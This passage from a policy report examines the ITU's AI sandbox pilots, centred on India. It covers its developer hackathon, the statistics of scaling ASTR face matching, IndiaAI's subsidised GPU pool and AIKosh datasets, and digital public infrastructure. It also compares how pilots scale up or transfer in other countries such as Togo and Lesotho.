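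An online round ran from 7 August to 30 September 2024, with 172 participants, 88 teams and 31 submissions. Twelve teams then met in New Delhi on 7 and 8 October for a 40-hour coding session, just before a large ITU standards conference in the same city. They could either build a machine-learning pipeline for 5G or 6G networks or write an application that helps such a network run itself. Both tasks followed ITU standards, including Y.3172. Project topics included traffic, flood monitoring, waste and women's safety.

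Teams received cloud credits worth Rs 83,500 (US$1,000). It is unclear whether each team received this amount or all the teams shared it. The credits would pay for one GPU for about 53 days at the Rs 65 an hour that India's national pool charges, which is enough to adapt a small model but not to train a large one.

Judges looked at how well each model worked, how useful it was for telecom networks and how well it fit the UN's development goals. Bustos Iliescu does not mention tests of fairness, robustness or safety. The event gave young developers practice with the ITU's pipeline. Most of the projects were probably early prototypes, since the developers had only 40 hours.

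The letter of intent on digital twins also provides for sandboxes, but no public source reports that the DoT and the ITU have opened one or tested anything in it.

The hackathon seems the most likely reason India is one of the ten pilot countries, since the ITU includes the event in its AI for Good stories and the organisers used the word "sandbox". Finalists and mentors also came from Tanzania and Zimbabwe, which are on the list, and from Nigeria and the United Kingdom, which are not, so taking part was evidently not enough to make a country a pilot. If the hackathon is the reason, India became a pilot through a contest for developers and has not yet shown publicly that it has tested a government service in the ITU's sandbox.

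### From a sandbox to a billion connections

A successful sandbox test is good evidence that a system works on data like the test data, but much weaker evidence about rare errors. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 legitimate connections through a tool and it flags none of them. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the tool would wrongly flag about 400,000 of 1.34 billion connections.

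In face matching, the number of possible mistakes also grows much faster than the number of photographs. A test with 10,000 photographs contains about 50 million pairs, while a collection of 1.34 billion contains about 900 quadrillion (9 followed by 17 zeros). If the model wrongly matched only one pair in a trillion, the test would almost certainly produce no false matches, but comparing the full collection would produce about 900,000. Checking names would not help much, because ASTR looks for matching faces with different names, and two strangers who look alike normally have different names. Requiring five or more matching photographs would remove most of these errors, but it would also miss the man with four forged cards.

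People also change their behaviour once a system is in use. Fraudsters who learn that ASTR looks for repeated faces can alter their photographs with AI or pay others to pose. A test from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to performance in 2027, even if the software is the same.

Governments also change how they use a system. C-DOT says in the prize entry that ASTR has helped to identify dead bodies after disasters, find missing persons and track people evading the police. A test on SIM fraud would not cover these uses. Photographs of disaster victims are very different from those on a SIM application, and a false match in a police search could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

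A *shadow trial* can close part of the gap between sandbox testing and full use. A new version of the system runs on live data for some weeks, but nobody acts on its results until staff have checked a sample by hand. For ASTR, staff would call a few thousand flagged customers before any of them lost a number. The Lab's timetable leaves five months for project work, which is enough for a small shadow trial, but does not require one.

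## India's shared compute, open datasets and digital public infrastructure

A sandbox needs processors and local test data, and India has national programmes for both. IANS reported that officials at the October workshop presented these programmes and the country's digital public infrastructure (DPI) as a model for the other pilot countries. Both programmes are part of the electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission, while most of the DPI predates the mission.

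### How the compute pool works

Private cloud companies own the 38,000 GPUs in the national pool, house them in their own data centres and rent them by the hour to government-approved users. The government pays part of the rent. The Mission's five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore includes about Rs 4,568 crore (44 per cent) for compute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank.

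In August 2024 IndiaAI, the ministry's division for the Mission, invited cloud companies to join a list of approved suppliers, a process Indian officials call *empanelment*. Nineteen companies applied and ten reached the price round, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. They offered 18,693 GPUs, almost twice the target of 10,000. They had already installed 14,461 of these, so at this stage the government was mostly gaining access to existing machines rather than prompting companies to buy new ones.

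The companies then bid an hourly price for each type of GPU. The lowest bid, known as L1, is the reference price. By March 2025 the companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 rates, according to a later reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025). Many of them must therefore have agreed to match a competitor's price. Further rounds brought the number of suppliers to 15 by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

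A government can quickly assemble a large pool this way without buying chips that lose most of their value in a few years. But this approach needs local companies that already have GPUs or expect enough customers to risk buying some. India has several, including Yotta Data Services, which planned to order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and another 45,000 of an earlier type, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Together, these would be about two and a half times the size of the national pool. Indian states can also run their own schemes. Gujarat now offers shared GPUs to its departments, public institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

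### Who may apply and what they pay

Start-ups, small businesses, universities, researchers, students and government agencies can apply for shared compute through an online portal. IndiaAI considers whether the applicant is eligible, how many hours it wants and how much subsidy it needs, and reviews large requests more closely, according to *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026). Government bodies have been the largest group of users, with 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, followed by start-ups and small firms with 46, early-stage start-ups with 30 and academics with 27 (IANS, 2026).

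The government pays up to 40 per cent of the compute bill and the user pays the rest. The average L1 (lowest-bid) price in early 2025 was Rs 115 an hour, which leaves Rs 69 after the full subsidy, close to the advertised Rs 65. This is consistent with the account of the minister in charge, who called Rs 65 an average, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). veda.ng, a personal website with a detailed review of the Mission's accounts, instead treats Rs 65 as the price of the weaker chips. The minister also gave a price of Rs 92 for the H100, an Nvidia GPU often used to train large models. That is 60 per cent of the lowest H100 bid, Rs 153, in the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

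Using 1,000 GPUs for 30 days takes 720,000 GPU-hours, which would cost a team Rs 4.68 crore (46.8 million rupees) at Rs 65 an hour. The actual bill depends heavily on the type of chip. The table applies a 40 per cent subsidy to the lowest on-demand bids of May 2025.

| Nvidia GPU | Lowest bid per hour | User's price per hour | 1,000 GPUs for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Rs 45 | Rs 27 | Rs 1.9 crore |
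| L40S | Rs 67.50 | Rs 40.50 | Rs 2.9 crore |
| H100 SXM | Rs 153 | Rs 92 | Rs 6.6 crore |
| B200 SXM | Rs 323 | Rs 194 | Rs 14.0 crore |

Booking an H100 for a whole month costs about an eighth less than the on-demand price. Even with that discount, anyone training a large model would pay well above the advertised average, while a start-up that only runs a small trained model could pay less than half that average.

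### One third of the global average

At the workshop, Scindia said that India provides its GPUs at about one third of the global average cost. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) makes nearly the same claim for the rate of Rs 65 an hour. If both are right, the global average is about Rs 195 an hour, or a little over US$2. PIB does not publish that average or say which GPUs and cloud companies it covers, and an average that includes many L4s will be far lower than one made up of H100s. Rs 92 for an H100 would be a third of about Rs 276, or roughly US$3, which is a believable commercial price for that chip.

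The claim also compares a subsidised price with what are presumably unsubsidised ones. The average Indian bid before the subsidy, Rs 115, is about 59 per cent of Rs 195. That is still cheap, but some suppliers may be unable to sustain it. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that, in October 2026, officials said suppliers needed to sell to other customers at higher, commercial rates to stay profitable. One third is therefore a plausible figure for what an approved user pays, but a poor guide to what compute costs in India or what another government would have to spend to offer the same price.

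Those who do get access pay less. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that the discount gives researchers an alternative to cloud services priced in dollars.

### How many GPUs are installed and in use

Officials describe GPUs as "onboarded" when a supplier has committed them to the pool, whether or not they are running. In June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Two of the larger companies, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not yet installed any, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. No later count of installed GPUs is public.

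The reported GPU total has hardly changed since. The head of IndiaAI put it at 38,000 in October 2025, according to APAC Media's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Pre-Events Highlight India's Vision*. The government told parliament it was 38,231 in March 2026, and Scindia said "more than 38,000" in October 2026. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had already announced the 20,000 additional GPUs in February, when Lokmat Times' *India to add 20,000 GPUs in a week* (2026) reported that they would be added within days. In October they were still "being added", and the bidding round that officials described that month was for 10,000. In March, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported a senior official's figure of 62,000 GPUs, which must include machines outside the pool or still on order.

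Only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal were in use in early 2026, according to Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026). Of 33,099 committed GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 (38 per cent) to users, who were running 7,418 (22 per cent), according to veda.ng, which cites an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers.

The government's own count of GPU-hours is consistent with this. By August 2026 it had granted 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours to 237 projects, ANI reported, which the whole pool could supply in about ten days. The figure almost certainly leaves out the companies that build large models, because one of them, Sarvam AI, alone received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Even with Sarvam's hours added, the total is only about a month of the pool's capacity.

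### Idle GPUs and waiting start-ups

In mid-October 2026 an official complained to Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India. Two weeks later, start-ups and investors described a shortage in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). GPU deliveries took three to four months, and a whole engineering team could lose a quarter waiting. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said the company wanted to spend more on GPUs but could not get them.

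Both accounts can be true, partly because several of the companies were waiting for GPUs to install in their own machines, whereas the pool rents out GPUs in someone else's data centre. The pool's terms also deter some users. A cloud consultant told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases is risky for teams adapting a model, whose work may take longer, and that start-ups with fixed-price contracts fear sudden rises in their compute costs. According to Subbarao, many of the pool's GPUs are better at running finished models than at training large ones. Telecomlive also reports that installation and allocation are slow and that some users cannot afford their share of the bill.

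This looks more like a mismatch between the GPU pool and its users' needs than a lack of demand. Another 10,000 GPUs would do little for a start-up that cannot pay 60 per cent of the rent, or that needs the same machines for a month.

In response, the government plans to encourage suppliers to sell their spare capacity anywhere in the world. In the latest bidding round, it also commits to buying five years of time on the 10,000 new GPUs and passing it on to applicants. At the earlier average of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, those 438 million GPU-hours would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire original budget for compute. Cheaper chips and users' payments would reduce that cost, perhaps by a lot. But taxpayers would take on the risk of idle machines, which suppliers have carried so far.

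### Where the money has gone

The Mission has spent far less than its headline budget. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reports actual spending of Rs 19 crore in 2024–25. The government then cut the 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore, and budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if it spends both amounts in full, it will have used about 18 per cent of the Mission's five-year budget after three years. Spending is low partly because compute subsidies depend on use, so idle GPUs cost the government little under the old terms.

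According to the Takshashila Institution, more than 85 per cent of the roughly Rs 1,100 crore in compute subsidies went to companies and institutes building Indian AI models. Takshashila describes the money as disbursed, but veda.ng, citing a parliamentary reply, reports that IndiaAI had received only Rs 401 crore in total by February 2026. Much of the Rs 1,100 crore had therefore probably been promised but not paid. The *Number of Our Users* page on IndiaAI's portal lists the total, which has since reached about Rs 1,326 crore, as "allocated".

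Whether this concentration is a fault depends on what the pool is for. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that India should give its subsidised GPUs to a few strong teams, because large models benefit from scale. Subbarao preferred a tiered system, in which researchers on Indian languages and safety get a basic allocation with little paperwork and start-ups get more by showing results. He warned that allocating GPUs first come, first served favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals. Balaji's approach makes sense for a country that wants its own large models. Subbarao's seems better for reaching farmers, doctors and teachers, the purpose Scindia described in New Delhi, because most services for them can run on a model that someone else has trained.

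### AIKosh

AIKosh is the Mission's website for sharing datasets and models. It had 367 datasets in May 2025. By February 2026, it had 7,541 datasets and 273 models, covering 20 sectors. The twentyfold increase in datasets over nine months probably came more from transferring existing government collections than from gathering new data.

By December 2025 the site had recorded 385,000 visits, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, according to PIB. That is between two and three downloads per registered user, and only three or four per catalogue item. PIB does not report which datasets people downloaded or what they made with them. A few thousand active users would be a respectable start for a technical site, but these figures are not evidence that open data has changed how Indian developers work.

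A developer in Nepal or Zambia would first need to know whether a dataset's licence allows reuse abroad. India has had a standard licence for non-sensitive government data since 2017, but PIB links it to data.gov.in, a site older than AIKosh. AIKosh also takes data from outside government, so its terms probably vary by dataset. Privacy is also a concern. According to veda.ng, the news site MediaNama noted that the ministry has not published its method for removing personal details from datasets.

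PIB counts AIKosh's datasets by sector, not by language, so AIKosh's language coverage is harder to judge than that of Bhashini, a separate public service for translation and speech. Bhashini covers more than 36 languages, combines over 350 AI models and has more than 450 active customers, which can build it into their own websites and apps. Quality surely differs between Hindi and the smaller languages, but PIB gives no error rates. Bhashini now runs on Yotta's cloud, according to a Yotta announcement published in February 2026 by NeGD, a government digital agency.

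AIKosh has a budget of about Rs 200 crore, or 2 per cent of the Mission's total. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the Mission should prioritise data over compute, because compute gets cheaper every year without public money and India's advantage lies in its languages. Subbarao similarly told Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus".

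The price part of this argument looked weaker by late October than it had in August, as buyers reported long queues and one founder said prices for industrial chips could swing by a factor of two or three. The part about data holds up better, because foreign companies have strong reasons to make faster chips but very little reason to record speech in India's smaller languages. Equal budgets for data and compute would make no sense, since recording speech costs far less than running thousands of GPUs. But doubling AIKosh's funding would take only about 4 per cent of the compute budget.

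Some of the most useful data cannot be published openly. In July 2026 industry leaders proposed *data trusts*, in which a university would hold data such as hospital records and let approved researchers use it under set rules. Vaishnaw said a pilot could start at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

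### Models built with public compute

The Mission had received 506 proposals for Indian foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) by April 2025. By August 2026 it had chosen 20. Twelve were for large models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and eight were for small language models. The table compares what the first four companies promised in spring 2025 with the launches the government listed in August 2026.

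| Company | Promised | In the August 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Open-source model with 120 billion parameters | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters |
| Soket AI | Open-source model with 120 billion parameters | Not listed |
| Gnani AI | Voice model with 14 billion parameters | Speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI | Text-to-speech model with 70 billion parameters | Not listed |

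The list may be incomplete, since Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* includes Soket among the companies that launched models at a summit in February 2026. Two other groups, BharatGen and Avataar AI, had launched multilingual models and a video generator. These launches came quickly, given that the programme chose its first company in April 2025.

The quality of the Indian models is less clear. Construction World reports that some of them beat leading foreign models on regional benchmarks, particularly at understanding documents, while the Takshashila Institution judges that American and Chinese companies still make the best reasoning models. Both can be true, because an Indian model may be the better choice for reading a scanned land record in Kannada even if a foreign one is better for mathematics.

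The companies keep the intellectual property in their models, so public money alone does not make a model free for others to use. Sarvam and Soket's promise to open-source their models is therefore the most valuable part of the programme for other pilot countries, because a ministry in Lusaka that used a closed Indian model would depend on a foreign supplier as much as if it used a closed American one.

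Accounts of what the state pays for these models conflict. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government covers all the compute costs of training a foundation model, but it also gives Sarvam's subsidy as Rs 98.68 crore out of a bill of Rs 246.71 crore, or 40 per cent. The government could receive a 1 to 2 per cent stake in Sarvam in return for the support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the reported company value of US$1.5 billion, the stake would be worth US$15 million to US$30 million, compared with a total compute bill of under US$30 million.

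### Identity, payments and data exchange

India's digital public infrastructure has three main layers. Aadhaar, the identity layer, gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. More than 1.3 billion people have one. A bank or ration shop can send the number and a fingerprint to the central system, which reports only whether they match.

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, moves money directly between accounts at different banks. A customer of one bank can scan a shop's printed code with any company's app and pay into the shopkeeper's account at another bank within seconds. August 2025 was the first month in which UPI handled more than 20 billion payments.

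India has licensed companies called *account aggregators* to handle data exchange. A shopkeeper who wants a loan can tell an aggregator to send six months of bank records to a lender. The aggregator passes on the encrypted records but cannot read them, and the shopkeeper can withdraw consent to further sharing. People can also keep official documents such as driving licences in a government app, DigiLocker.

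PIB's argument that AI is now "following the same path" as Aadhaar and UPI is only partly right. Once UPI existed, each new user cost almost nothing to add and made it more useful to everyone else. A GPU has limited capacity, so one project's use leaves less for others. Datasets and open-weight models are much closer to UPI in this respect.

Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot for farmers, shows how AI can use these systems. The government pays eligible farmers Rs 6,000 a year, in instalments, into bank accounts linked to their Aadhaar numbers. A farmer whose money has not arrived can ask the chatbot why by speaking in a regional language. Speech and translation software from Bhashini turns the question into text that the chatbot can process. The chatbot then finds the farmer's record and answers in the same language.

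Without Aadhaar and the payment records, the chatbot could only give the scheme's general rules. Errors in those records also limit how much it can help. If a clerk misspelled a name and the bank account was never linked to the right Aadhaar number, the chatbot explains the problem clearly, but the farmer still has to find an official who can fix it.

### Evidence and criticism of DPI

The best evidence that digital identity can help comes from before Aadhaar was widespread. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, studied smartcards with fingerprint data in the state of Andhra Pradesh. The government introduced the cards area by area, in random order, across a population of 19 million. With the cards, workers on a public jobs scheme received their wages faster and lost less to corruption, and access to the scheme did not fall. The time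 workers saved was worth about as much as the system cost.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by the same three economists, reports a worse result in Jharkhand, where the government required Aadhaar fingerprint checks for subsidised food. The checks alone did not reduce theft. People who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10 per cent less food on average. When officials later used the data from the checks to cut supplies to shops, theft fell, but more eligible people went without rations.

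The rules probably explain the difference more than the technology does. Andhra Pradesh still paid people who had no card, while Jharkhand was much stricter. Critics such as the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera have long argued that compulsory checks deny food to people entitled to it, including manual workers with worn fingerprints. The government replies that the law allows other proof of identity and that no one should lose benefits over a failed scan. That is a good rule, but it protects people only if shopkeepers follow it.

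The World Bank's Findex surveys found that the share of Indian adults with a bank account rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to around 80 per cent in 2017. Aadhaar made it cheaper to open accounts, but the government also ran a large campaign to open free accounts in those years, so Aadhaar explains only part of the increase. In 2021, about a third of Indian account holders had not used their account in the past year.

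Critics of Aadhaar worry about surveillance because its single number can link a person's records in many databases. India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare and taxes in 2018. It accepted that the central system collects little data and does not record the purpose of an identity check, but it struck down the rule that let private companies demand the number. Parliament and the government have since allowed some voluntary private use again. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government exempt its own agencies, the bodies that critics of state surveillance worry about most, although PIB presents the Act as a safeguard that applies to everyone who handles personal data.

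Digital public infrastructure also makes companies dependent on government decisions. Since 2020, government policy has made most UPI payments free for shops, so banks and payment apps earn very little from them and rely partly on yearly subsidies. Shops and customers probably save far more in fees than the subsidy costs, but if parliament cut it, banks would have less reason to maintain the service. GPU suppliers face a similar risk, because the government sets their terms, approves their customers and pays part of the bill.

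### What a small country would need

Mozambique, with about 35 million people, is among the poorest of the ten pilot countries. The table gives a rough assessment of what each Indian system would need in a country like Mozambique.

| System | What India relied on | In a small low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| GPU pool | Competing local cloud companies; money for subsidies | Probably few or no local bidders; the subsidy is affordable with outside help |
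| Open datasets | Digitised records; a licence for reuse; staff to remove personal details | A licence is easy to adopt; many records are still on paper |
| National models | Hundreds of capable teams; thousands of GPUs | Adapting an open-weight model is far more realistic |
| Identity and payments | Mass registration; phones and bank accounts; large public agencies | Fewer people have phones; mobile money can partly replace banks |

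Finding companies to compete for the contract and enough users for the machines is a bigger obstacle to a GPU pool than funding the subsidy. Mozambique, for example, would need about 900 GPUs to match India's provision per person. Running them for a year at the Indian bid price of Rs 115 an hour would cost about Rs 91 crore, or US$10 million. A 40 per cent subsidy would cover US$4 million of that, which a development bank could easily fund. But if Mozambique used the same share of its GPUs as India did in early 2026, only about 200 would be busy, and no company would invest on those terms without a guarantee.

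The government could instead give its researchers vouchers for GPUs in other countries. That would keep the useful part of the Indian model, a discount for approved users, without requiring a local data centre. But it would require paying in foreign currency and sending data abroad, and the latter may rule out health records. Indian suppliers could sell their spare GPU capacity this way, but officials want them to charge foreigners commercial rates, so a team in Maputo would not get the Rs 65 price.

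Language limits what other countries can reuse from India. An Indian speech model will not recognise Makhuwa, the most common first language in Mozambique. But the method of collecting speech from volunteers and publishing it under an open licence may be the easiest part of India's offering to copy, because it costs little and needs no large domestic market.

Digital identity is the slowest and riskiest part to copy. India issued its first Aadhaar numbers in 2010, but passed a law to govern them only in 2016 and a general data protection law only in 2023. A country that starts now could pass both laws before issuing any numbers, and guarantee people the right to use other forms of proof before anyone needs a fingerprint scan to get food. For payments, Mozambicans already use mobile money, so their government might get further by making the existing services work with one another than by building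 a version of UPI.

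## From pilot projects to wider use across countries

A *pilot* is a trial with few users, a limited area and an end date, run to help decide whether to go further. For example, 500 farmers in one Tanzanian district might try a crop-disease app for six months. *Scaling up* means offering the same service to far more people and funding it as a routine expense, as the agriculture ministry would if it offered the app nationwide and paid for it every year. *Transfer* means adapting something that worked in one country for use in another, as a team in Zambia would if it retrained the app on photographs of Zambian fields.

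In its concept note for the Lab, the ITU promises to take countries "beyond isolated pilots". Indian officials want India to lead the exchange between regions.

### Why pilots end when the money does

Donors usually fund pilots through grants with an end date, while a ministry works from a yearly budget with no line for the new system. When the grant ends, the ministry has to pay for staff, repairs and compute from the same budget as salaries and medicines. Costs also rise with use. Suppose a farming chatbot costs one US cent per question and each farmer asks one question a week. The yearly bill would be US$2,600 for 5,000 farmers, a small sum for a donor, but US$2.6 million for 5 million farmers.

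Many pilots also have no one in government responsible for them. Charities and donors were running so many small, separate phone and internet health projects in Uganda that in 2012 the health ministry halted those it had not approved.

Good results do not guarantee that a pilot will continue, either. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their messages to residents. The cities kept the change in only 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. They were most likely to keep a change if it altered a message they already sent. Conditions in Mozambique are very different, but a ministry there may also find it easier to keep an AI tool that is part of an existing helpline than a separate app.

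Even a pilot that a permanent institution takes over may stop working. In *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) tested a scheme that had done well in earlier trials, hiring extra teachers on short-term contracts. They randomly assigned which of 192 primary schools got a teacher and whether the charity World Vision or the government ran the scheme. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's teachers, on the same contracts, had no effect. Bold and colleagues blame delays and political opposition, including from the teachers' union. This was not a technology project, but it is a rare direct comparison, and it suggests that success by a start-up or a university in a sandbox is weak evidence of what a ministry could do with the same software.

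The evidence on transfer is more encouraging, at least for simple services. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Raissa Fabregas and colleagues, 2025) combines six experiments in which three organisations texted farming advice to about 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages raised the odds that a farmer followed the advice by 22 per cent, and the results were similar enough that the researchers could not rule out a single common effect across the experiments. If 20 per cent of farmers would have bought the recommended product without the messages, about 23 per cent would buy it with them, or 34 more farmers in every thousand. The gain is small, but text messages cost very little to send.

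The ITU's remedy for isolated pilots is a set of reusable datasets, tools, documentation and AI models for particular sectors. These would save a Zambian team from starting from scratch, but they do not ensure that a ministry budgets for the running costs. In *AI Ready*, the ITU recommends "dedicated, multi-year public funding" for AI research and experiments, while the Lab's plan covers ten months.

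### The other nine pilot countries

The ITU has published little about what the other nine countries did in the sandbox. Its launch article and concept note describe no projects in those countries and give no measured results.

ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a related collection of 160 AI use cases from 2025, includes entries from the pilot countries India, Tanzania, the United Arab Emirates, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The other five pilot countries are not among the 28 countries it lists. A use case describes what an AI system does or could do, so an entry is not evidence that the system reached the public.

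Tanzania was also due to hold a youth robotics challenge on 29 April 2026, according to the ITU's events list. In Mozambique, the work closest to the Lab seems to be on policy. Whitehead (2026), in *ITU Chief Praises Mozambique's Digital Transformation Progress*, reports that the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, praised the country's progress, including an emerging national AI strategy. Nepal was consulting the public on a draft AI policy in 2025. It already had a government app, Nagarik, with more than 65 services, and an AI tool added to the app could reach its existing users.

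Projects in local languages may be the most likely to transfer among these countries, because several of their languages cross borders. A speech dataset in Swahili, Tanzania's national language, would also be useful in Kenya and Uganda. People speak Shona in Zimbabwe and Mozambique, and Nyanja (also called Chewa) in Zambia and Mozambique. Three ministries that each need a voice service in Nyanja could share the cost of the recordings, but each would still have to test the service on its own citizens' accents.

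### What India could pass on

India's datasets and models would be most useful in Nepal. The two most common first languages there, Nepali and Maithili, are among the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, so speech and translation tools that India builds for its own citizens could work in Nepal with fairly little change. African teams would gain more from India's methods and from open-weight models they can adapt.

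Standards take longer to spread but can reach more countries. A country submits a written proposal to one of the ITU's study groups, the other members discuss and amend it, and the ITU publishes the agreed text for anyone to use. India has already led the work on two ITU texts, D.1140 on digital identity systems and D.1141 on data protection, and the DoT has proposed its format for recording AI incidents. Indian engineers who proposed a standard for remote-controlled robots had to change its focus after the first round of comments, and the ITU group was still discussing it in 2025.

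India can also train people and host meetings. One example is the May 2025 standards workshop in New Delhi, which Japan's communications ministry paid for. According to ITU's *Workshop on AI Standards for increasing the efficiency of telecommunications/ICTs*, 76 people from six South Asian countries attended, and the organisers trained 56. The attendance list includes at least 12 officials from the other five countries: four each from Bangladesh and Bhutan, two from Nepal, and one each from the Maldives and Sri Lanka. At least 20 of the others worked for the DoT, so Indian officials probably benefited most from this regional event.

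The participants acted out an ITU standards meeting, for which they wrote five practice proposals. Three came from India, one from Bhutan and one from Bangladesh. The Bhutanese proposal was about digital twins in culture, tourism and education. Two of the Indian ones came from a DoT official who had also lectured at the workshop. The DoT academy that hosted the workshop published a guide to writing ITU proposals. Participants received certificates based on attendance, participation and quizzes. The participants liked the role play, and some wanted a whole day for it, but they found the programme too full.

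They also praised a session by Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit that builds AI tools for poorer communities. Wadhwani AI advised asking first whether a problem needs AI, and worrying more about the data than the algorithm. Sharing such advice costs almost nothing and could save a small ministry a lot of money.

This is a respectable output for four days, but a better test would be whether Bhutan or Nepal later submitted real proposals and persuaded other countries to accept them. The secretary-general's March 2026 report to the ITU Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), gave the Japanese project's result as a headcount of 253 people from 16 member states, trained at workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia.

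Judging by the workshop, India could lead without paying for everything. A richer country could fund the travel, India could provide speakers and demonstrate working systems, and the ITU could supply the course. But to help the other pilot countries, the organisers would have to reserve most of the seats for them.

### Three other routes

**Togo's AI Lab** is a team of about 40 people, run by the ministry for digital transformation with the University of California, Berkeley. It is partly funded by the Fund for Innovation in Development, which the French government backs. The team combines government records, maps and satellite images to answer questions from ministries. For a new hospital in the north, it compared population, existing clinics, travel distances and poverty to find the area with the greatest need. Each ministry that receives a data dashboard names a "key user", and the team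 trains decision-makers as well as technicians. In a little over a year, it trained more than 1,500 people and supported twenty ministries, according to the fund's *Inside the Togo AI Lab* (2026). These figures are the funder's own and do not measure whether patients are better off.

The Togolese lab grew out of a pilot that researchers evaluated. In 2020 the government's Novissi programme used satellite images and mobile phone records to decide who should get emergency cash during the pandemic. *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Emily Aiken and colleagues, 2022) found that this method missed 4 to 21 per cent fewer of the people it should have reached than the government's alternative, which was to choose whole areas. It would have missed 9 to 35 per cent more than a method based on a full register of households, which Togo did not have. The pilot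 lasted because the ministry turned it into a permanent team with its own staff and took on other problems, though the team still relies partly on a grant.

**Lesotho** started with a plan. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint* that it was the first country to use the UN's blueprint for national AI and data strategies, and that it had begun the first phase of national work on compute by September 2026. This method establishes what the country needs before building anything. The Lab moves much faster, allocating compute in month 3. The risk of planning first is that a government can spend a year on a strategy and have no money left to carry it out. Lesotho's work was too recent in September to have shown results.

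UNDP and the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation that develops decentralised computing technology, want to help governments run AI services without relying on the large American cloud companies. Sabin (2026) reported in August, in *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants*, that they planned to choose five countries and build one project in each around a problem that the government proposes. One idea was to analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while keeping the data under the government's control. Sabin does not report who pays. The pilots had not started, but UNDP had already named its criteria for judging them: cost, ease of use and whether the officials involved think the technology is worth scaling.

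Naming the criteria in advance is a strength, and the Lab would benefit from doing the same. The third criterion is weak because officials who have spent months on a project tend to like it. A government that builds on DFINITY's tools would also replace one foreign supplier with another, unless it can move its software elsewhere.

Of the three, Togo's approach has the most to show. It also depends on a large permanent staff, which a ten-month Lab cannot supply.

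### Criticism of AI for Good

Companies and governments sponsor parts of AI for Good, and critics suspect that this limits what people can say there. At the 2025 summit, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane said that organisers had made her remove material, including criticism of Meta and references to Gaza, from her keynote shortly before she gave it. The ITU replied that speakers were welcome to share their personal views. Sponsors can also gain customers. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is a partner in the ITU's plan for AI clubs in schools in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire.

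State influence is a separate worry. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* argues that China understands better than others that standards bodies make the real rules when governments cannot agree on treaties. It quotes Arnaud Taddei, chair of the ITU's security study group, complaining that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. The article thus criticizes the countries that stay away as much as it criticizes China.

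The ITU says its AI work rests on resolutions that its member states adopted. It also lists its outside contributions, with names, purposes and amounts. The 2025 list includes CHF 20,000 from Innovate Australia to sponsor that year's summit (ITU, 2026). The list is useful because it shows who paid, but it does not show what the sponsor received in return.

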